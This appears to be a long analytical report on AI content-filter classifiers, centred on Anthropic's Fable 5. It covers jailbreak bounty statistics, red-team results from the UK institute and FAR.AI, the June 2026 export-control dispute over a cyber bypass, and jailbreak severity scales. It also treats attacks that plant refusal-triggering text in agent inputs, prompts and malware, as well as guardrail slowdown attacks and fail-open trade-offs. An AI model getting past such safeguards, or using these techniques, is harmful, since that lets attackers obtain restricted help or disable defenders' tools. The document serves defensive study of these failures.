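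The European Union's Digital Services Act requires services that host users' content to give those users a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict access to that content, according to the European Commission. Anthropic accepts that the Act covers "some aspects" of its Claude.ai service. Neither statement settles whether a blocked question to a chatbot counts as restricted content.

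## Whether a bypass shows that the filter has failed

All sides in the dispute over Fable 5 accept that somebody will get past any filter. They disagree mainly about what a bypass proves, which depends on what the attacker gains and how much work the bypass took.

### What a jailbreak gives an attacker

In July 2026 Anthropic published a list, in four groups, of the cybersecurity requests that Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems. They should also block high-risk dual-use work, such as writing exploits, which is routine for both hired testers and criminals. Fable 5 allows some low-risk dual-use work, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, but blocks a large part of it as a safety margin. The classifiers should allow benign work, such as debugging.

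A minor jailbreak takes the user into the safety margin, or sometimes slightly past it, and yields help that was probably available elsewhere. A narrow harmful jailbreak may give an attacker one part of an attack but not the rest, while a universal jailbreak can help at every stage.

The difference matters most when the harm takes many steps. Suppose a novice needs ten detailed answers to build a weapon, and a jailbreak works on half of such questions. If the questions are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 0.1%. With a jailbreak that works on 95% of questions, it is about 60%. The 0.1% figure understates the risk because an attacker can retry or combine several narrow jailbreaks, but the broader jailbreak is still more dangerous.

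Hacking can take fewer steps, since a single unknown flaw in software that millions of people run may be enough to do serious damage. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, discussed below, allows a higher rating for finding such a flaw, even if the jailbreak technique is narrow or unreliable. Knowing that a jailbreak is narrow should therefore be more reassuring in biology than in cybersecurity.

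### What the bounty hunters found

The first Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of a set of machine-written prompts from 86% to 4.4%. Those prompts were fixed in advance, whereas real attackers change their approach after each failure, so Anthropic also offered the public money to attack the system. It reports that this bounty turned up one universal jailbreak.

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar bounties on four later systems. They gave testers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign. Language models graded each answer against key points drawn from what an unguarded model would write. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. The team called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it drew more than five answers that met this threshold.

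| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| First cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The last column gives exact Poisson intervals, the range of true rates consistent with each count if vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a steady rate. The intervals overlap a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues reported 2.2 times fewer vulnerabilities per attempt for the exchange classifier than for the older pair (the published counts give 2.1), but the counts alone do not establish that improvement. If the two systems were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would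 occur about one time in four. For the production system against the older pair, the corresponding chance is about one in seven.

Pooling the three newer designs gives somewhat better evidence. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the older pair, a result that good would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. So the newer approach probably helped, though we can't tell from these counts which version helped most.

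Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because one skilled tester can send thousands of related queries, which are not independent. The conditions also changed between campaigns. The older pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, though Cunningham and colleagues thought this difference mattered little. For the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, showed testers sample questions with the marking criteria, and paid relatively more for attacks that worked on everything. Better-informed testers should find more bypasses, which would make the newer systems' results more impressive, but it may also have been harder to get answers to the new questions.

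Filters can also be compared by how long a bypass takes. Four of the 13 attacks on the older pair got answers to all eight questions, and the testers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. The longer time is encouraging, but it comes from a single attack.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and got past it once, and the one who succeeded had spent 30 hours. An attacker cannot know in advance whether they will be lucky, so the total is a better guide to the expected effort than the 30 hours. But with only one success, the total is consistent with any rate from about one vulnerability per 310 hours to one per 69,000.

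The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the production system also depends on how "universal" is defined. The single high-risk vulnerability drew answers to at least six of the eight questions, which seems to make it universal if a jailbreak only has to work on most of them. The claim holds under a stricter definition, which requires answers to all eight in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

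A bounty result also depends on who took part. No bounty hunter's attack on the first cascade produced answers to every question in that much detail. Expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### How long specialists needed

The UK's AI Security Institute employs experts who try to get past safeguards, and its record is the most useful outside measure of how much effort that takes. Over several generations of models, the time its testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly. For some categories of request, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

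The effort needed to bypass safeguards varies as much within a model as between models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the head of the institute's red team (staff who simulate attacks) said his team needed about five hours to get one model to answer biological misuse requests but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He credited the improvement to developers' investment in safeguards, not to more capable models. A company with a strong filter for biology may therefore have weak filters for other harms.

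The institute's 2026 results, mostly about cybersecurity, are less comforting. In April its testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, including long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives an account from inside the red team.

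The institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. The jailbroken model seemed to perform as well as usual on public tests of hacking skill, whereas Claude had performed worse under some earlier attacks on Anthropic's classifiers. OpenAI said it fixed the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

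*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the think tank CNAS, relays a result on Fable 5 from Anthropic's system card. The institute's testers developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agent tasks within days. Anthropic says that no tester found a universal jailbreak before launch. Both statements can be true if the institute's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of task to count as universal, but CNAS does not say how broad it was.

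These six hours and the 1,736 hours of Anthropic's bounty don't show how much stronger one filter is than the other, because the tests differed. The institute's specialists had their own automated tools and were attacking cyber safeguards, while the bounty hunters were mostly trying to get answers about weapons of mass destruction. In February 2026, after Anthropic had published its bounty results, the institute also introduced an automated jailbreak search that CNAS considers the strongest yet against models whose inner workings are secret, so a filter that held in January may not hold as well now.

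### Tests across several companies

Comparing developers fairly requires attacking all of their models in the same way, as FAR.AI did with four leading models in July 2026. According to its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the testers collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each model, across five areas of risk. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area.

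| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure is a lower limit because the search failed, so it does not show whether somebody with $15,000 would succeed. The search used only known techniques, and a more inventive attacker might do better. The UK institute, for example, found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6 before launch, but the released Sol model then resisted all 1,500 of FAR.AI's attacks. The fixes in between may explain part of the difference, but so may the skill of the testers. FAR.AI presents its standard as a minimum that any frontier model should meet.

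FAR.AI had earlier helped to test versions of the classifiers made by Anthropic, one of the companies it ranked. But it used the same method for all four models, and differences this large are hard to explain by favouritism. The differences also show that a good defence is possible with current engineering. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the attacks on Grok cost only $24 in the cyber area, and that anyone could find some of their components with 15 minutes of searching online.

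The newest figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in late 2026. It covers 54 models and measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards on chemical or biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the chance was 5.7% for chemical requests and 6.2% for biological ones. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% for chemical requests.

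Even at these low rates, an attacker who keeps trying may succeed. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach about 50% after 12 attempts at a 5.7% success rate, or after about 50 attempts at 1.4%. Real attempts are not independent, because the same trick may keep failing for the same reason, while a persistent attacker learns from each failure. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. However, a success in these tests may be narrow. The tests also cover all of a model's defences together, so they cannot show how much the classifiers contribute.

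### The order of June 2026

The most consequential bypass so far was, by Anthropic's account, a small one. Within days of Fable 5's launch, researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Their report reached the US government, and on 12 June Anthropic received the export control order against foreign nationals, which covered its own foreign employees.

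CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* makes clear that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check where their users come from.

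The government's reasons are known mostly from secondhand accounts. According to CNAS, officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", but gave little indication of how dangerous the results were.

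Anthropic gave a different account on the day of the order. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration it had reviewed showed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models could find them without a bypass.

Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models and had involved only "routine defensive cybersecurity work".

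Anthropic's comparison with other models is the best evidence in the case, and it supports the view that the results Amazon's researchers reported gave attackers little or nothing new. It is weaker evidence about how far the technique reaches, because the check Anthropic described was only whether other models could match those results. A tester would also have to try the technique on harder targets, where Fable 5 is better than other models. Anthropic said the technique exposed nothing unique, which implies some confidence about its reach, but its post doesn't describe such a test.

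Calling the work routine and defensive is also a little generous. Anthropic's July list puts exploit development among the high-risk tasks that Fable 5's classifiers should block. A demonstration that any small model could write may be harmless, but Anthropic's own rules did not clearly permit producing it. The filter therefore did make a classification error.

Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed with Anthropic about the severity. It called the bypass "minor" at most and the American response outsized, but admitted knowing few of the specifics. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* was more sceptical and focused on the repair.

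Anthropic added a classifier to close the bypass, and by its own measurement the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also wrongly flags routine coding more often. Anthropic said that when the technique does get through, the answer may lack the detail an attacker would need. Mythos 5 returned to a set of US organisations on 26 June, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July.

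Tom's Hardware objected that a classifier tuned to one known technique does nothing about techniques that nobody has found yet. Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, because the repair detects the request and doesn't change the model's abilities. This is true of every classifier, so it is a reason to expect another bypass rather than a defect specific to this repair. But the 99% is a poor measure of the model's safety after its return, because it only shows how well Anthropic blocked one known technique.

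### How severe was it?

Much of the June dispute arose because the company and the government had no agreed way to rate how severe a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic proposed a draft scale that it had developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times worse than the one below. A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes, and the total determines its level. The rater may then raise that level, for instance if the flaw will take a long time to fix, but may not lower it.

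A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other features. The table applies the axes to the Amazon bypass.

| Axis | What it measures | The Amazon bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the attacker gets beyond existing tools | None, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | Probably above zero, since it found several vulnerabilities |
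| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Unclear, though the model wrote demonstration code once |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Possibly high, since Techzine called it trivial |

If Anthropic's account is correct, the bypass is therefore CJS-0, and the last three rows do not matter. If government experts had judged the capability gain even slightly above zero, those rows would have counted, and some of them look unfavourable. The scale alone would not have settled the June dispute, but it would have narrowed the dispute to whether Fable 5 had done anything that other tools could not. Two teams with the same report could test that within days.

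The moving baseline is the scale's most debatable feature. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been severe. The same discovery today would score zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw. This makes sense if the scale is meant to measure what an attacker gains from one jailbreak at one moment. But the baseline includes other companies' models, some of which are easy to break. If an attacker can get a capability from a rival's weakly guarded model for $58, a jailbreak that unlocks the same capability in a well-guarded model will score low. Severity ratings could then fall across the industry while the public becomes less safe.

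The scale also rates a technique only by what it yields on the current model. A technique that allows only trivial bug-finding today might allow something much worse on a stronger successor with a similar filter, so an operator would be unwise to ignore a CJS-0 report. Anthropic fixed the Amazon bypass despite considering it harmless.

Others have proposed different measures. CNAS proposed four axes of its own, including depth, which is whether a jailbreak survives long agent tasks or works only in a single exchange. The UK institute's results suggest that depth is worth recording, since its testers took days instead of hours to extend the Fable 5 jailbreak from single exchanges to long agent tasks. An older scoring system, described in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, counts how many models and companies a technique affects. According to Kumari's *Explained*, Microsoft advises judging an incident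 by its consequences, such as whether somebody gained unauthorised access to data.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a framework that closely resembles Anthropic's draft. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four factors, which match Anthropic's axes under slightly different names. Capability gain again counts most and limits how much the other factors can change the result. A 3 on this factor means the jailbroken model is about as useful for attacks as one with no safeguards, and a 0 means ordinary security practice should deal with the problem.

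The Amazon bypass would presumably score 0 for capability gain here too. As of December 2026, however, the framework was still a first version, open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advised people not to rely on it yet. The companies that wrote it also build the models it will be used to rate. Techzine had remarked in the summer that Anthropic was trying to write the rules for the whole industry. The scores will be more credible if someone other than the developer assigns them.

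### Does any bypass disqualify a filter?

Under a strict rule, a filter has failed as soon as somebody gets past it, and its operator should then withdraw the model. The June order came close to applying this rule. Anthropic replied that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases. The UK institute's results support this, since it has found a way past every system it tested. The government was also inconsistent, as Forkast pointed out, since GPT-5.6 went on sale although testers had found comparable weaknesses in it.

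A supporter of the rule could accept this consequence and argue that no company should release models this capable. That position is coherent, but it doesn't depend on any particular bypass. Everybody knew before June that someone would get past Fable 5's filter, so a bypass is new evidence only if it was easier than expected, reached further, or gave the attacker more. By that standard, the Amazon report, as Anthropic describes it, was weak evidence against the filter. A universal jailbreak that works on long hacking tasks and takes a few hours to develop is strong evidence against relying on a filter.

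The opposing view, that a filter is good enough if it makes attacks expensive and other defences stand behind it, has weaknesses too. A cost of $14,200 deters a curious student much more than a ransomware gang, for which it is a modest investment. Attackers can also share the cost. If a hundred people use a jailbreak that cost $14,200 to find, that is $142 each, and if the finder posts it online, everyone else can use it for free. How long attacks stay expensive therefore depends on how quickly the operator learns of a jailbreak and blocks it.

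Further layers help only if they fail on different attacks. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of attacks and later monitoring, used alone, would miss 20%. If the two fail independently, 1% of attacks escape both. But an attack disguised well enough to get past the classifier may also get past the monitor, and in the worst case the full 5% escape. None of the published tests measures this overlap on live traffic.

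The argument that a filter can still be useful after a bypass, because it adds to the effort an attack takes and other safeguards back it up, is fairly persuasive for biological and chemical weapons. A novice needs many correct answers in a row, and Anthropic's classifiers have held up best in this area, although the best evidence for that is the company's own. The argument is much less persuasive for hacking, where one good answer may be enough. Skilled testers have repeatedly found universal jailbreaks in leading models within hours, and the jailbroken models seem to work as well as ever. An operator that releases a strong hacking model behind a classifier therefore depends heavily on its other safeguards and on fixing bypasses quickly.

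The speed of repair depends in turn on whether people who find jailbreaks report them. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for Fable 5's cyber safeguards when the model returned, and promised to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the programme for its openness. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a secrecy agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and warn other companies that have the same weakness. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity, and most other laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

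## How the filter can be turned against users or break down

A jailbreak exploits a classifier's false negatives. An attacker can also exploit false positives by slipping text into someone else's prompts that makes the classifier flag that person's harmless requests. The service then stops working for the victim, which security researchers call a denial of service.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao first described this attack in October 2024 and set it out in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2025). In their main scenario, the victim's software wraps every request in a stored template, and the attacker uses phishing or a software flaw to add a short string of seemingly meaningless words to that template. They tested the attack on general questions, programming problems, mathematics and reading tasks.

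An attacker with full access to Llama Guard 3's weights could make it block over 97% of requests with about 30 characters. Such access is realistic because Meta publishes the weights. An attacker who could only send queries and see the results still got about 85% of requests blocked. The attack was much weaker against GPT-4o, which refused at most 15.5% of requests, although that test measured the model's own refusals rather than blocks by a separate classifier.

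Zhang and colleagues tried two technical defences, random changes to the input and a protective prompt. These made the attack less successful but also made the filter much less accurate. In some versions, it caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless ones. The researchers also recommended ordinary protection against phishing and a manual check of the whole system when many requests fail.

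Somebody who can edit files on a victim's computer can usually do worse things than trigger a content filter, so the attack matters more if it needs less access. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) showed one way to carry it out with less access. The attack targeted systems that look up passages in a large document collection before answering, and assumed that the attacker could add text to the collection, for instance by editing a public web page. In one set of tests, the researchers planted one text per targeted question, at most about 0.11% of the collection. GPT-4 then refused 79% of the targeted questions from one dataset and about 25% from each of two others. These too were the model's own refusals, and the models tested are now old.

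### Planted text in files and web pages

Agents make planted text a more practical threat because they fetch web pages, logs and files without anyone checking them first. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* describes a test string that triggered a refusal, which Anthropic published so developers could check how their software handled one. Anyone could plant the string in a support ticket or web page to stop an agent that read it. If the software kept the string in the conversation history, every later request also failed until somebody removed it. Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026.

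*The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes how this affected one agent's owner. The agent's scheduled tasks stopped without an error message, as they might after a timeout or a bug. The logs showed usage policy violations, so the owner suspected the agent's instructions, removed one of its goals, and spent another twelve hours on the problem. This is a single account, but it is consistent with Frichette's description.

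The test string triggered a refusal by design, so neither account shows how easily ordinary text can trip Anthropic's classifiers. Malware found in June 2026 is better evidence. A version of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through packages of open-source code, opened with text about weapons, in a place where it had no effect on the program. Its purpose was to stop AI tools that inspect suspicious files. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, gave the file to several models:

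| Model and how Cohen ran it | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude, in every setup | Blocked |
| Gemini, through the developer interface | Blocked |
| Gemini, in the chatbot | Identified the malware |
| ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen | Identified the malware |

In the blocked cases, the models had often begun to describe the malicious code correctly before a separate safety layer replaced the answer with a refusal. If the scanning software treats a missing answer as "nothing found", the safety filter's false positive causes the scanner to miss the malware. A company using a carefully guarded model for this job would then be worse off than one using a loosely guarded model. This is another argument for giving vetted defenders a version with fewer filters.

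Cohen works for JFrog, a company that sells security tools, and tested only one file, using configurations from a single month. According to an analysis quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), the trick works against careless systems that rely on a language model first, but conventional scanning rules still catch the malware. SC Media reported that related attacks in the wider campaign had affected 473 package files and that one wave had infected legitimate bioinformatics tools.

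At least one group with political targets has used the same idea. ESET, a security company, found a decoy question about nuclear weapons in a script that a Russia-aligned group had used against a target in Ukraine. The decoy shows that the attackers expected an AI scanner, but it doesn't show that a scanner failed. Other attackers try to mislead the scanner instead of stopping it. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes scripts found in March with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the company's detection system.

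The best remedy, which Cohen advises, is to treat a refusal as no result and send the file to another kind of scanner or to a person. Text written to manipulate an AI reader is also a good reason to suspect the file. Developers can build both rules into a scanner without waiting for a better classifier. A general-purpose agent is harder to protect, because if it abandons every page containing suspicious text, an attacker can still stop it easily by planting such text.

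### When flags count against an account

A wrong block stops one of the victim's requests, while a suspension can cut off a whole company's access. Counting flags by account creates this risk. An agent that sends its full history with each request may send the same planted text 50 times in one task, and an automated system could treat this as a user repeatedly trying to get forbidden help. The log in *The Refusal String Attack* recorded violations by the victim, and nothing in the excerpted entries pointed to whoever had planted the text.

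If a thief uses a company's stolen access key to ask for malware, the classifier correctly flags the requests, but the company gets blamed for them. A more accurate classifier would not help the company and might get it suspended sooner. Only other evidence, such as a sudden change in location or in the kind of request, can show that somebody else is using the key.

The process Microsoft describes for its Azure OpenAI service offers some protection. Once Microsoft has confirmed a certain amount of abuse, it emails the customer and usually lets them explain or fix the problem before suspending access. It makes exceptions for severe or recurring abuse. But both attacks can look severe or recurring, since planted text may trigger the same flag all day and a thief may start with the most harmful requests.

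An operator could reduce this risk by recording whether the flagged words came from the user, a file or a web page, and by counting repeated flags on the same text only once. But a user who wants forbidden help can put the request in a file and claim that somebody else wrote it, so a person still has to review serious cases before the operator closes an account.

### When the classifier is slow or down

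A classifier can also fail without an attacker. If it stops responding, the operator must either let traffic through unchecked (failing open) or block it until the classifier returns (failing closed).

Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour and its classifier is down for 30 minutes. Of the 500,000 requests in that time, 1 in 100,000 is harmful, and the classifier would normally catch 95% of those. The costs of the two choices are then:

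- **Failing open:** about 4.75 more harmful requests than usual reach the model, whose own training may refuse some of them.
- **Failing closed:** about 499,995 harmless requests go unanswered.

If each unanswered request costs its user 10 cents' worth of time, failing closed costs about $50,000. That is worthwhile only if the average extra harmful request would do more than about $10,500 of damage. Insults and most petty scams do much less damage than that, so a filter against them can reasonably fail open. Real help with a biological weapon could do far more, so failing closed is easy to defend in that case.

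The calculation assumes that attackers don't know about the outage. If they found out and sent 1,000 harmful requests in the half hour, the break-even damage would fall to about $53 per request. An attacker who can cause the outage can also choose when to send those requests, so the usual base rate can't be used to estimate how many would arrive during it.

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied guardrails that check an AI agent's actions. These guardrails are language models that write out a safety analysis before each action the agent takes. Attackers may be able to lengthen these analyses by planting text for the guardrail to read. In the study, planted text made the analyses 13 to 63 times longer than normal across eight guard models. The attack also worked on stronger models, and a common filter for planted instructions failed to detect it.

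In one experiment, an agent did ten shopping tasks on a website containing such text. The average check took 35 seconds, up from 1.3. Zhou and colleagues then set a limit of 30 seconds per check and tried both policies. When the system failed open, the agent entered payment details and placed an order in a task where 10 of the 11 steps had timed out. When it failed closed, the system blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks, compared with five on the clean site. (It completed six when failing open, but with only ten tasks these differences could easily be chance.)

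One slow check can also delay other users. When several agents shared a guardrail, a single planted document held up the other agents for about two minutes. A classifier that only computes a score should be much less vulnerable, because it doesn't write an analysis that an attacker could lengthen. Linear probes have this advantage, and they also need little compute.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins whether the operator stops service or runs the model unguarded when the filter is unavailable. That is true if the operator must apply the same policy to everything. But an operator can let an agent keep reading pages and hold its payments and deletions until the check finishes. For a chatbot, the operator could send all traffic to a less capable model during an outage. Users would get worse answers for half an hour, but they would still have service, and the more capable model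 would not run unguarded.

### Answers cut off partway

If a classifier stops a harmful answer during streaming, the operator can't take back the part the user has already read. If it stops a harmless answer, the fragment may mislead the user, for example when an answer about a medicine gives the dose first and the warnings last.

Software runs the same risk if it treats a partial answer as complete. According to Microsoft's support forum, Azure's filter can cut off or block an answer, occasionally when the content is harmless source code. Code that has been cut off will often fail to run, which reveals the problem, but a list of security rules may load without an error when half of it is missing and leave a system exposed.

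An operator can reduce this problem by showing text slightly after the model writes it. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, holding back the latest 100 delays the answer by two seconds and lets the classifier check those tokens before the user sees them. The delay helps less when the classifier flags an answer only after hundreds of tokens. For short answers that a program will act on, waiting until the classifier has approved the whole text is safer.

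Errors in the filter itself can be just as confusing. In *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a developer on OpenAI's forum shared a model reply from January 2024 that was marked as finished and had a count of 1,192 tokens, but contained no text. It also included a filter error message that described the contents as "not filtered". A developer who checked only whether the reply was marked as finished would have missed the fault.

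### Confident errors on unfamiliar traffic

A classifier can fail when its traffic changes, even if it has no technical faults. One trained on short chats may do badly after the operator launches a coding agent that reads thousands of lines of logs. Changing the model can have the same effect, and a linear probe always needs retraining after such a change because its weights only suit the activations of the model it was trained on.

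Majhi and colleagues, whose three-stage cascade let most unfamiliar attacks through, also tested individual classifiers. The table shows three of them. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from their published precision and recall, which are rounded.

| Classifier | Familiar attacks caught | Unfamiliar attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged in the unfamiliar test, out of 100 |
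|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (cheap, counts words and letter sequences) | 95.9% | 26.0% | About 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B (fine-tuned language model) | 97.1% | 66.5% | About 22 |
| Mamba-130M (small neural network) | 95.6% | 97.5% | About 41 |

LightGBM's F1 score fell from 0.968 to 0.412 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model gives almost no weight to words that were missing from its training data, so it classifies attacks that use new vocabulary as harmless.

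Majhi and colleagues present the small neural network as the answer, with an F1 score of 0.981 on the unfamiliar test. But a filter that flagged everything would have scored 0.985, because attacks made up 97% of the test. The network did distinguish harmless prompts from attacks to some extent, but it flagged 41% of the harmless ones, and an operator could hardly put it in front of real users at that rate. The test included only 100 harmless prompts, so the true rate could be about ten points higher or lower.

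The classifier that needs more compute isn't always better. When the team disguised familiar attacks with odd spellings and invisible characters, LightGBM scored 0.948 and Gemma only 0.687, so an operator can't assume that the last stage of a cascade will correct the first stage's mistakes.

Sending more borderline cases to the neural network helped a little. When Majhi and colleagues tripled the width of the uncertain score band, the cascade's F1 score on unfamiliar attacks rose from 0.478 to 0.573, but most of the missed attacks scored outside even the wider band. To catch those, the operator has to send the later stages some of the traffic that the first stage scores as clearly harmless, which takes more computation.

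## Whether conversations must be stored to catch misuse

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can miss an attack spread across several exchanges. To detect such an attack, an operator has to keep some information after the model has answered. How much it keeps matters a great deal to users, but operators may use the word "screening" for any of four practices.

| What the operator does | What exists afterwards | Who could learn something from it |
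|---|---|---|
| Scores a message and discards it | Nothing, apart from the effects of any block | Nobody, although the operator's software briefly handled the readable text |
| Keeps the score | A record that an account sent a certain kind of message at a certain time | The operator's staff |
| Keeps the text | The whole conversation | Anyone who can reach the storage and unlock it, including a thief or a court |
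| Lets a person read the text | The conversation and the reader's notes | The reader and anyone the reader tells |

Classifier scores reveal much less than the text of a conversation, but they can still be sensitive. If a law firm's account sets off a biological weapons classifier 40 times in a week, anyone who sees the scores can guess what kind of case the firm has taken on.

Providers may keep classifier results even under zero data retention agreements. Anthropic says it still retains the results of its safety classifiers under these agreements to enforce its usage policy. It may also keep the text to comply with the law or to "combat misuse or harm". OpenAI's zero data retention keeps customer content out of its logs, but its documentation treats classifier outputs as metadata, separate from that content, so it could still keep the outputs. OpenAI also keeps any image that its classifier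 flags as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's agreement.

### The case for keeping the text

Anthropic argues that attackers can spread serious misuse over many sessions and accounts. Each piece can look harmless by itself, so a system that keeps no record of past exchanges cannot recognise the attack. Anthropic concluded that effective detection requires storing data "for a meaningful period of time".

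There is good evidence that some risks appear only over several interactions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) summarises a case from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The operation targeted about 50 organisations. OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic on privacy, says the same about these risks. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which somebody might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

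Each piece looks harmless in Houze's example, but this is less true of best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives as a reason for storage. In this attack, somebody sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. All the variations ask for the same forbidden thing, so the classifier will probably flag many of them. A count of flags per account would then expose the attack without any stored text.

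The last step is the weakest, because a system can forget the text and still remember the scores. Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and that one account sends ten messages of a kind that attackers send three times as often as other people do. If the messages are independent, each one triples the odds that the account is an attacker's:

odds after ten messages = (1/99,999) × 3^10 ≈ 0.59

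That is a probability of about 37%, up from 0.003% after a single message. The operator can calculate this by storing only one running number per account.

Real messages aren't independent, though. A hired penetration tester asks one suspicious question after another and would soon reach the same total as a criminal. Someone who can see what each of them asked, and in what order, has a better chance of telling them apart. Scores also fail when an attacker splits a forbidden request into fragments that are dangerous only in combination, because if each fragment scores zero, so does the total.

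Perhaps the best reason to keep the text of conversations is that operators learn about new attacks only after people have started using them. They can then run an updated classifier over the past month's conversations to see who else used the technique. The old classifier's scores are little help, because that classifier missed the attack.

Storing summaries instead of full conversations is a possible compromise. According to C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude*, one of Anthropic's methods combines summaries of many interactions to detect large-scale harms such as influence operations. A summary could record that a user asked about a company's remote access software and leave out the company's passwords. But it would still reveal the subject of the conversation, and nobody could later recover a detail left out because it seemed unimportant.

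The argument therefore supports keeping some record, and text will catch some attacks that scores miss. But it doesn't show that the AI company itself must hold the text. It also doesn't justify a 30-day retention period, since a patient attacker can spread the work over two months.

### The 30-day rule and Anthropic's change of course

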